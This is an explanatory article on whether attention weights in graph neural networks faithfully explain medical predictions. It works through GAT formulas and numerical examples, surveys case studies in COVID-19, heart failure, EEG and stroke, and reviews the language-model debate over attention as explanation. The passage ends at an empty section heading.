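# Attention weights as explanations of graph neural network predictions in medicine

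## How a graph neural network makes a medical prediction, and what it means to explain one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The model repeatedly combines each node's data with that of its neighbours and makes a prediction from the result. Medical researchers use GNNs to diagnose disease, estimate a patient's risk, and look for the genes or brain regions involved in an illness. Many of these models compute attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set each neighbour's share of the combination. Medical papers often present these weights as the reasons for a prediction, but researchers disagree about whether that interpretation is correct.

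### What the nodes and edges stand for

*Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration* (Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies that combined several kinds of medical data in graph models. The nodes were mostly patients, brain regions, or genes and proteins.

In a patient graph, each node is a person, with features such as age, test results or measurements from a scan. An edge joins two people whose features are alike. Researchers usually compute these edges themselves by choosing a measure of similarity, such as correlation or distance, and then either joining the pairs that pass a threshold or joining each patient to a fixed number of the most similar patients. A single graph holds all the patients, some with a known diagnosis and some without, and the GNN predicts the missing diagnoses.

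A brain graph usually represents one person. *Graph-Based Deep Learning for Medical Diagnosis and Analysis* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2021) describes two common forms. In both, the nodes are brain regions. The edges are either anatomical connections or correlations between the regions' activity, measured with functional MRI, a scan that tracks brain activity over time. Since the diagnosis applies to the whole person, the model has to pool all the nodes into a single vector before it predicts.

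Gene and protein graphs usually take their edges from earlier research, such as findings that two proteins interact. A gene node's features might be how active that gene is in a tumour sample. Graphs of medical concepts mix several types of node. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give the example of a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, that links patients to diseases or symptoms. An edge might record that a patient has a symptom.

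These differences affect what an explanation of a prediction means. If an explanation highlights an edge between two proteins, a biologist can check it, because the edge stands for a biological finding. An edge between two patients depends on a similarity score and a cut-off that an analyst picked, so it might not exist with a different cut-off.

### One round of message passing

A GNN works in rounds, or layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split a round into three computations. Write $h_i$ for the vector of numbers that currently represents node $i$, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ for its neighbours. First the model computes a message for each neighbour $j$ from the two nodes' vectors and the relation $r_{ij}$ between them:

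$$m_{ij} = \text{MSG}(h_i, h_j, r_{ij})$$

Then it aggregates the messages that reach node $i$, for instance by adding or averaging them:

$$M_i = \text{AGG}(\{m_{ij} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\})$$

Finally it combines the aggregate with the node's old vector to get the new one:

$$h_i' = \text{UPDATE}(M_i, h_i)$$

Every node goes through the same steps at once. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, points out that the aggregation has to give the same result whatever order the neighbours come in, so sums, means and maxima are the usual choices. The message and update functions are the same at every node, so one trained model can run on graphs of different sizes.

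After one round, a patient's vector contains data from the patient's direct neighbours. After two, it also contains data from the neighbours' neighbours. In general, a network of $L$ layers draws only on nodes up to $L$ steps away. A two-layer model's prediction for a patient can therefore depend on someone who shares no edge with that patient.

### How attention sets the shares

Simpler GNNs fix in advance how much each neighbour contributes. They weight all neighbours equally or according to how many connections each has. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which learns these weights from the data.

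For a node $i$ and a neighbour $j$, the GAT first computes a raw score:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{\top}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right)$$

The model learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ in training. The symbol $\|$ means that the two vectors are joined end to end into one longer vector. The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, which the original GAT multiplies by 0.2.

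The softmax function then turns the raw scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1 over the neighbourhood:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The node's new vector is the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, which usually passes through one more nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\right)$$

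Suppose a model predicts whether a patient is at high risk of readmission to hospital, and the patient has three neighbours, A, B and C, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Let each neighbour's message $W h_j$ be a single number, and let the model predict "high risk" when the weighted sum of the messages is above 0.5. For simplicity, this example omits $\sigma$ and the self-loop, which makes a node count as its own neighbour in the GAT of Veličković and colleagues.

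| Neighbour | Raw score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Message | Weight × message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.9 | 0.599 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.4 | 0.098 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.706 |

The model predicts high risk. With equal weights, the sum would have been about 0.467 and the model would have predicted low risk, so in this case the attention weights changed the prediction. The softmax also exaggerates differences in raw scores, since each extra point multiplies a neighbour's weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

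The scoring formula has an odd property, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*. The vector $a$ splits into two halves, one that multiplies the patient's own vector and one that multiplies the neighbour's, so the raw score is

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1^{\top} W h_i + a_2^{\top} W h_j\right)$$

The first term is the same for all of a patient's neighbours. Neither LeakyReLU nor the softmax changes the order of the scores, so only the second term affects the ranking, and it does not depend on the patient. A, B and C will therefore rank in the same order for any other patient who has them as neighbours, and only the spread of the weights can differ. If a second patient's own term is lower by 3, the sums inside the brackets become −1, −2 and −3, the raw scores −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and the weights about 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269.

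That is a real limit if a neighbour's relevance ought to depend on the patient, as when a neighbour with diabetes is informative mainly about other people with diabetes. Brody and colleagues proposed a changed formula, GATv2, which applies the vector $a$ after the LeakyReLU:

$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

GATv2's order of operations lets different nodes rank the same neighbours differently. In an artificial task built to show the difference, each node must find the one neighbour that carries the same letter and copy its number. A GAT with a single set of attention weights could not learn even the training examples. GATv2 got every training and test case right, with up to 100 neighbours to choose from.

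Most GATs have more than one set of attention weights. Veličković and colleagues ran several copies of the calculation, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$, because this made training more stable. The model joins the heads' outputs end to end in the inner layers and averages them in the last one. Different heads can rank the same neighbours differently, even in the original GAT.

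By the second layer, A's vector already contains data from A's own neighbours, so a weight of 0.665 on A there would apply to a mixture of several people's data. A model with eight heads and two layers also gives every edge sixteen attention weights. If a figure in a medical paper shows one weight per neighbour, someone has chosen a head and a layer or averaged over them.

### What an explanation can point to

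An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to a prediction. On a graph, that part can be an edge, a node or a feature. For the readmission patient, an edge explanation would highlight the link to A, a node explanation would highlight A as a person, and a feature explanation would highlight a detail such as A's kidney function. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) evaluates edge and feature attributions separately, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

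A GAT's attention weights belong to edges. The weight of 0.665 gives A's share but doesn't show which of A's test results made a difference. Some medical models instead assign attention weights to features or to whole types of data.

Explanations can also be either built-in or post-hoc. A built-in explanation is a score that the model computes while it predicts, and attention weights are the most common kind. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to the model after training. Built-in scores require no extra computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, warns against trusting them more just because they are part of the model's computation. It argues that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method.

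### Four post-hoc methods

**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. The simplest methods use the gradient's size as the input's importance. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the patient's actual data. Ying and colleagues consider gradients a poor fit for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and the gradient may be large only in a narrow range between the two.

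**SHAP** (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) starts from the model's average output and adds the patient's features one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the output. A feature's effect can depend on which features were added before it, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the average output and this patient's output. The exact calculation is rarely feasible, and even approximations can take weeks on data with very many features, according to Sadeghi and colleagues.

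**Permutation importance** shuffles one feature's values among patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) express the result as the ratio of the model's error after shuffling to its error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. The ratio describes the model's reliance on the feature across a group of patients, whereas SHAP explains one patient's prediction.

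Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer for graphs. To explain a prediction, it learns one mask that assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1, and a second mask for the features. It adjusts both so that the model still makes the original prediction with high probability when given the masked graph. A penalty on the size of the masks pushes most entries towards 0, and the edges that keep high values form the explanation.

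Permutation importance has a known weakness in medicine, where many measurements are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling correlated features is misleading when the model is flexible. If an analyst shuffles systolic blood pressure but not diastolic pressure, some of the resulting records combine values that no real person has, and the model's errors on them reveal little about how it makes predictions for real patients.

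Patient graphs add their own difficulty, which Sadeghi and colleagues describe for studies that remove a whole type of data, such as all the genetic measurements, to see how much accuracy falls. If the edges were based on similarity in those measurements, the analyst must either rebuild the edges or keep them. Rebuilding them changes the graph as well as the features, so the comparison is no longer fair. Keeping them leaves patients joined to people they no longer resemble. The analyst faces the same choice when shuffling a feature that helped to define the edges.

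### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often treat as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine largely means how well it fits what doctors already know.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose a GNN learns to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, but most of the scans from patients with the disease came from one hospital, and the model has learned to rely on traces of that hospital's scanner. An explanation that highlights the hippocampus, which the disease is known to damage, would be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights the scanner traces would be faithful but implausible to a neurologist. The second explanation would be more useful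 because it would reveal that the model should not be used on patients.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation are evidence only of its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would perform better, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task.

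In medical work, it is easy to confuse a plausible explanation with one that describes what the model used, because the standard check is to compare an explanation with known biology. Sadeghi and colleagues applied four post-hoc methods, including SHAP and a relative of GNNExplainer, to one GNN that classifies Alzheimer's disease from gene activity and two other kinds of molecular data. The methods' lists of the 30 most important features overlapped only in part. The researchers then looked up which biological processes each list pointed to. Together, the lists pointed to 18 processes related to Alzheimer's disease. SHAP's list pointed to ten of them, a sensitivity analysis to six, and the gradient and masking methods to two each. SHAP's list is therefore the most plausible of the four, but this comparison can't show which list best describes what the model used, because a model can classify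 patients well from signals that biologists haven't yet linked to the disease.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Tests of faithfulness mostly work by changing the graph and checking whether the prediction changes. An explanation is sufficient if the highlighted part of the graph alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing that part changes it. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation should be both. Papers often report the two as a pair of fidelity scores. On the usual reading, given in *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024), Fid⁺ is close to 1 for a necessary explanation and Fid⁻ is close to 0 for a sufficient one.

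In the readmission example, neighbour A is both sufficient and necessary for the high-risk prediction. If only A remains, its attention weight becomes 1 and the sum is 0.9, which is still high risk, so A is sufficient. If A is removed, the softmax raises the weights of B and C from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731 and 0.269. The sum falls to about 0.32 and the prediction changes to low risk, so A is also necessary. B is neither sufficient nor necessary, because the sum is 0.4 (low risk) with B alone and about 0.80 (high risk) without it. Deleting a neighbour from a GAT also changes the weights of those that remain, so the test does not measure the effect of removing one contribution alone.

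Part of a graph is often sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that answers "yes" whenever a graph contains at least one edge. In a triangle, any single edge is sufficient for that answer, but no single edge is necessary, because removing it leaves the other two. Something similar can happen in a patient graph when several neighbours carry the same information. Each may be enough for the prediction, so no single one is necessary. Conversely, if a prediction depends on a closed loop of edges, every edge in the loop is necessary but none is sufficient alone.

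Azzolin and colleagues measure both properties by degree. They make many random changes to the graph and record how often the predicted label changes. Let $p_{\text{rest}}$ be that frequency when the changes affect only the part outside the explanation, and $p_{\text{expl}}$ the frequency when they affect only the explanation itself. Then

$$\text{Suf} = \exp(-p_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - \exp(-p_{\text{expl}})$$

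and the degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero whenever either of them is. The single edge in the triangle has the highest possible sufficiency, zero necessity, and so zero faithfulness.

This version of sufficiency is stricter than the plain one because the prediction must stay the same when the rest of the graph is partly changed, as well as when it is removed completely. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" if every node has at least one neighbour. One edge of the triangle, with its two end nodes, passes the plain test. It fails the stricter one, because adding back the third node without its edges changes the answer to "no". Two papers can therefore both report that an explanation is sufficient but mean different things.

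Nerini and colleagues test an explanation by deleting edges one at a time, starting with the one it ranks highest. They count how often the model's output falls further than it does when they delete edges in random order, so the test needs no yes-or-no verdict. An explanation that does no better than random order gives the user no information about the model. They generated about two million explanations with eight methods on ten tasks. Several widely used methods scored badly, even though they gave nearly the same explanation each time they ran on the same input and model.

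## The case for reading attention weights as explanations

Many medical researchers who build attention-based GNNs treat the attention weights as a record of how the model reached its prediction. Their best argument is that the weights are part of the calculation, so the prediction depends on them, whereas SHAP and GNNExplainer only estimate how a finished model behaves. Hazra and Ghosh (2025), in *Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection*, call attention "inherent" interpretability for this reason. Berkani (2025), in *APC-GNN++*, objects that post-hoc methods keep the explanation separate from the prediction process.

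The weights also require no extra computation, which matters in clinics with little computing power. In *Graph Attention Networks for Detecting Epilepsy from EEG Signals Using Accessible Hardware*, Mazurek, Moore and Crimi (2025) trained their model on a free online service and ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

Attention weights also have the advantage of being specific to each patient, unlike permutation importance. In a patient graph, each neighbour that receives a weight is a real patient. Keicher, Burwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal graph attention network for COVID-19 outcome prediction*, observe that doctors also reason partly from similar patients whose outcomes they know. A doctor could look up the neighbours with the highest weights and see how the disease progressed in those patients, which would be especially useful when the disease is new.

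Some researchers use graph models mainly because they can help explain predictions. In *Graph Neural Networks for Heart Failure Prediction*, Oss Boll, Amirahmadi and colleagues (2024) found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees and ignores links between patients, almost matched their best graph model on one measure of accuracy (0.513 against 0.517). They still saw an advantage in the graph model because it lets people examine the relationships behind a prediction.

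Attention weights are often high for patients or brain connections that a specialist would expect to matter. Researchers train the model on diagnoses without labeling which patients or connections are important, so they take the match as a sign that the model has learned something real about the disease.

### Tracing a prediction to earlier patients

Keicher and colleagues' model, U-GAT, predicts whether a COVID-19 patient will need intensive care or a ventilator, and whether the patient will survive. The main data came from 132 patients at a Munich hospital in 2020. The researchers also predicted illness severity in 894 patients from a public dataset. U-GAT combines a CT scan of the lungs with age, vital signs and blood tests, and connects each patient to the seven most similar ones. To make a prediction for a new Munich patient, it places them in a small graph with 18 patients from the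 training data.

The GAT in this model has two layers, each with its own attention weights. To get a single number for each earlier patient, the researchers put each layer's weights in a matrix, with one row for every patient who receives messages, and multiplied the two matrices:

$$A = A^{(2)}A^{(1)}, \qquad A_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha^{(2)}_{ij}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{jk}$$

The sum covers every two-step route from patient $k$ to patient $i$. The readmission patient has second-layer weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on A, B and C. Suppose that A's first-layer weight on another patient, D, is 0.6, B's is 0.2 and C's is zero. D's combined weight is then 0.665 × 0.6 + 0.245 × 0.2, or about 0.448, although D shares no edge with the readmission patient.

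The product includes the shares but leaves out the matrices $W$ and the nonlinear function between the layers, so the actual influence of D's data on the prediction may be higher or lower than 0.448. The product still looks like a complete account of where the prediction came from because each of its rows adds up to 1.

Keicher and colleagues show the result for one test patient in a figure, where thicker lines mark neighbours with higher combined weights. The figure also includes CT images and key measurements for the patient and the top-weighted neighbour. Neighbours with the same outcome as the patient received more weight than those with the opposite outcome. High weights did not always go to the neighbours with the most similar measurements, which the researchers take as evidence that attention adds information the similarity graph lacks.

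They did not ask doctors to assess this explanation, or test it by removing the top neighbour to see whether the prediction changed. The support for it is indirect and comes from comparisons of accuracy, including average precision, which is higher when the model ranks the patients who will need intensive care above the rest. With the same image features, the GAT scored 0.672 and GraphSAGE, a GNN without attention, scored 0.628.

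The study's preprint, *U-GAT* (Keicher, Burwinkel and colleagues, 2021), includes a simpler method for comparison that the main text of the published paper omits. It predicts a patient's outcome by a vote among the patient's neighbours in the same graph, giving more weight to more similar neighbours. This method scored 0.659, although the GAT did clearly better once the researchers fixed a cut-off for predicting admission. All these scores varied by about 0.1 between test runs. The graph may therefore already contain much of the useful information about which patients resemble each other. The researchers built it by giving more weight to measurements that predicted the outcome.

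U-GAT also uses the original GAT formula, so each head ranks the same neighbours in the same order for every patient. Its weights are specific to a patient mainly because each patient has different neighbours.

The heart failure model also uses a patient graph. Oss Boll and colleagues linked each of 4,760 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, to the three others with the most similar diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. They trained a GAT and a Graph Transformer, a related model with a different attention formula. The attention weights in their paper come from the Graph Transformer, which detected more of the heart failure cases.

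In the model's final layer, the attention weights formed two clusters, one high and one low. The researchers conclude that the model treated each neighbour as either important or unimportant. This is possible, but the softmax exaggerates differences between neighbours, so the clusters alone don't show that the model had separated relevant patients from irrelevant ones.

The paper then presents four patients chosen at random, one for each combination of prediction and true outcome, with their neighbours, attention maps and medical records. One patient without heart failure had coronary disease and had undergone bypass surgery. The model put high weights on neighbours with heart failure and wrongly predicted heart failure for this patient, so the weights suggest a natural explanation of this error.

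Two of the other cases are harder to interpret. The model gave very little weight to the neighbours of a patient whose heart failure it predicted correctly, and Oss Boll and colleagues infer that it relied on the patient's own strong signs of the disease. It also gave low weights to the neighbours of a patient whose heart failure it missed, and they attribute that error to the patient's unusual history of septicaemia and breast cancer. Deleting the neighbours and running the model again would have tested both explanations. The researchers report no such test and list the use of attention as an explanation among their study's limitations.

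### Maps of brain connections

Mazurek and colleagues describe explanation, rather than classification, as their main aim. They used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 163 people with epilepsy and 138 without it in rural Nigeria and Guinea-Bissau. Each person wore a consumer headset with 14 scalp electrodes. Each electrode is a node in the graph, and an edge joins every pair. The model has two GATv2 layers with six attention heads each.

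The researchers averaged the six heads of the last layer to produce one weight per connection. They drew the results on an outline of the brain, with separate maps for each country. The strongest connections were within the frontal area and between the frontal and temporal areas.

Averaging makes the map readable but hides differences between heads. A connection with a weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in another gets the same average as one with 0.5 in both. The map also leaves out the first layer, which already mixes information between electrodes.

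The researchers offer three checks:

- **Medical literature.** Epileptic seizures often begin in the frontal or temporal lobes, so the maps are plausible. However, the studies they cite report both weaker and stronger connections in these areas, so the literature would fit a wide range of results.
- **Agreement between countries.** The two maps highlighted the same connections, even though the model was more accurate on the data from Guinea-Bissau. This is better evidence, because a chance pattern would be unlikely to appear twice. But both datasets came from the same type of headset, and frontal electrodes readily pick up eye movements, so a shared artefact could also produce matching maps.
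- **A second method.** Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method based on gradients, gave high scores to many of the same electrodes. It scored electrodes rather than connections, so it supports the general location but not the individual edges.

Hazra and Ghosh also averaged attention weights across people for their depression model. They used two public EEG datasets, one with 28 people with depression and 28 healthy people, and the other with 23 of each. They displayed the average weights for each layer as a grid of 19 by 19 electrodes, then subtracted the depression group's average from the healthy group's. The healthy group had higher weights on connections between the back of the head and the frontal and parietal areas, while the depression group had higher weights on some frontal connections near the midline.

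A group map of this kind can suggest how depression affects the brain. But it omits the patient-specific detail that made attention attractive, so a doctor can't use it to learn why the model classified a particular patient as depressed.

Hazra and Ghosh also ran GNNExplainer on the same model and found a similar pattern. This is more relevant to faithfulness than agreement with earlier EEG studies is, because both methods describe the same model. But Hazra and Ghosh compared the maps only by eye, and two group averages can look alike even if the methods disagree about most individuals.

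The model's design creates a further problem for the maps. It multiplies each message by the attention weight and also by a second learned number between 0 and 1, called an edge gate:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,W h_j\right)$$

The maps show only the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, but the model multiplies each message by both its attention weight and its gate. A connection with a weight of 0.6 and a gate of 0.1 has a multiplier of 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a gate of 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.27. The first would look twice as important on the map, although the second's multiplier is more than four times as large.

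### Diagnostic criteria as nodes

Attention weights are easier to understand when the nodes represent features doctors already look for. *MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) presents a model that classifies medical images using five named criteria. For skin lesions, these are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope) and vascular patterns. The researchers chose different sets of five for breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, and tested the model on one public dataset for each image type.

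MedCORE uses learned weights in three places. One set determines which parts of the image count towards each criterion. A GAT layer with four heads then combines each criterion's vector with those of the others, so that an irregular border can count for more in an asymmetrical lesion. A final set determines how much each criterion counts towards the diagnosis.

The user receives the diagnosis, a heatmap and a reliability score for each criterion. The paper does not show the GAT's own weights, which would indicate how the criteria affected each other. Without them, the reliability scores are harder to interpret, because by that stage the vector labelled "border irregularity" also contains information from the other four criteria.

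Khan and colleagues tested the parts of the model by removing them. The average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 87.0% to 85.0% without the GAT, and to 85.3% when every criterion counted equally. These results show that the weights help the model classify images, but not that the highest-scoring criterion was the reason for a particular diagnosis. The researchers leave expert validation of the criteria to future work.

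### From weight to influence

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, take the interpretation of weights furthest, by converting them into percentages of a prediction. They used records of 519,000 hospital stays to predict which stroke patients would develop rigidity, or stiff muscles. Each patient has a separate graph, in which the nodes are 73 features such as age and stroke severity. One attention weight, $\beta_i$, sets feature $i$'s share of the final sum, and the researchers use it as the feature's importance. For the effect of feature $j$ through feature $i$, they multiply it by the edge weight:

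$$\text{Int}_{ji} = \alpha_{ji} \times \beta_i$$

The paper's example is a man for whom the GATv2 model gave an 87.4% probability of rigidity. According to the paper, his score on a standard scale of stroke severity contributed 10.259% to the prediction, and a quarter of that contribution came from his thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a blood clot.

Xu and colleagues checked the weights against SHAP rankings, but they calculated SHAP for three other models, not for the GATv2 model itself. They report that the same three predictors ranked highest in all the models. Yet two of the three, including the stroke scale score, are missing from the GATv2 model's top ten features by $\beta_i$, where the year of admission ranks second. Those two appear only in a separate list of the features that passed the most information to others. A stroke specialist found the example clinically meaningful, and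 the researchers acknowledge that using attention as an explanation remains disputed.

All these uses of attention assume that a larger weight means a larger influence on the output, and the percentages make this assumption explicit. A neighbour's contribution to the sum is its weight multiplied by its message. In the original readmission example, A had both the largest weight and the largest message, so the weights ranked the neighbours correctly. If A's message were 0.1 and B's were 0.9, A would still have a weight of 0.665 but would add only 0.067 to the sum, while B, with a weight of 0.245, would add 0.221. The rest of the model can then amplify some parts of the sum and cancel others. A weight of 10% is therefore 10% of the prediction only if the messages are similar in size and direction and the later steps treat them alike.

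## The case against reading attention weights as explanations

The main objections to reading attention weights as explanations come from research on language models, where researchers began to dispute the question in 2019. The models they studied worked much like a graph attention layer, with words in place of neighbours. An encoder turned each word into a vector, an attention layer gave each vector a weight, and the model made its prediction from the weighted sum. The encoder was usually a recurrent network, which reads a text in order, so each word's vector also contains information about the surrounding words.

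### The dispute over language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both properties on film reviews, news articles and other texts. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia.

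The first test compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and the other by gradient size, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.38 for summaries in the diabetes class, 0.47 for the other summaries in that task, and about 0.42 for anaemia. On a task that separated hockey from baseball posts, it was only about 0.1. Attention agreed just as weakly with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single word is deleted. The gradients and the leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better.

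When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. They suspect that the recurrent network weakens the correlation by mixing information between words before the attention layer weights them. A high weight on one word's vector may then reflect information from other words.

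For the second test, they kept the trained model but changed its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but both gave an output of 0.01. Since either set produces the same prediction, it is hard to argue that "waste" was the reason for it.

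The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives that resembled the original weights. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a summary identify diabetes almost on their own. Attention may therefore be a better guide when the evidence is concentrated in a few places than when it is spread across the input.

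In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the most important inputs to the attention layer itself, regardless of what the encoder had done earlier. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final classification step. On four datasets of reviews and questions, this changed the predicted label in only about 9% to 14% of cases. They had expected a larger effect because these models usually spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

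A text often contains several sentences that point to the same label, so this result doesn't prove that the attention weights highlighted the wrong one. Serrano and Smith therefore ran a second test. They removed items from the top of the attention ranking until the label changed, then did the same with a ranking based on gradients. The better ranking is the one that changes the label after fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Attention still did better than a random order in many cases, and Serrano and Smith describe it as a noisy predictor of importance.

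They also trained models with no encoder, in which each vector represented a single word. In these models, attention identified important words about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result with their simpler encoder, although the two teams used different tests.

### What the reply rescued

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlation but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so it would not have produced the weights inserted afterwards. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. With 179 words in an average film review and a single number as the output, many combinations of weights will produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide "an explanation"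 without being the only possible one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every word. Accuracy barely changed on two news tasks, so those tasks could not be used to test whether learned weights explain anything. Attention helped more on the medical tasks.

Next, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. For comparison, they also gave it the weights of an "adversary", a model trained to reproduce the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. Unlike the earlier search, the adversary's training had to find one set of model parameters that worked for the whole dataset.

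| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Original model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simpler model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simpler model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simpler model, weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simpler model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

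For diabetes, the original model's weights were much more useful than the adversary's. The same was true of film reviews, where the F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. Anaemia was the exception, with almost no difference between the two sets of weights.

These results support the claim that attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task, but they provide less support for the claim that the weights explain an individual prediction. Weights that help a second model must highlight words that are informative about diabetes, but the first model may still have relied on something else for a particular patient. The adversarial models also matched the original models' accuracy on the diabetes and anaemia tasks and two review tasks while using substantially different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should worry anyone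 who wants one faithful account of a prediction from attention, although the weights may still offer a plausible one.

Both sides relied mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical analysis of the question, points out. Researchers can also study tasks in which the correct output depends on only a small part of the input, so they can define what the weights should select. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, showed that a model can be accurate on such a task while its attention fails to identify the relevant part. Ordinary training produced some models with this problem, and training methods that concentrate the weights on fewer inputs made it less severe.

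### Attention weights have no sign

The softmax produces only positive weights, so a weight can't show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this problem. They take the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation score, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

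$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

$\Delta C$ is positive if the input supported the prediction, and negative if the model became more confident without the input, meaning the input counted against the prediction. A violation occurs when the explanation score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For attention weights, that means every case where the most attended input counted against the prediction.

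Attention failed this test in 31% of cases on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, 28% on news articles, and 40% on questions about images. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the sign of the gradient lowered them less, to between 16% and 27%.

A high attention weight does not show whether an input raised or lowered a prediction. In one negative review, the customer praised the "good service" but also wrote "horrible garbage". Attention could highlight both phrases, even though they pushed the prediction in opposite directions. In a medical graph, a neighbouring patient who returned to hospital may raise a patient's predicted risk, while another who recovered well at home may lower it. If the model gives both neighbours a high weight, they look alike on the attention map.

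Removing an input can create an unnatural text or image, so Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing it. The test may still favour gradients somewhat, because gradients also measure how the output responds to changes in the input. But common tests of faithfulness would have missed the problem, because they gave similar scores to explanations with the right sign and those with the wrong one. Violations became more frequent as the researchers added layers to the models.

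### Why the problem arises in graphs

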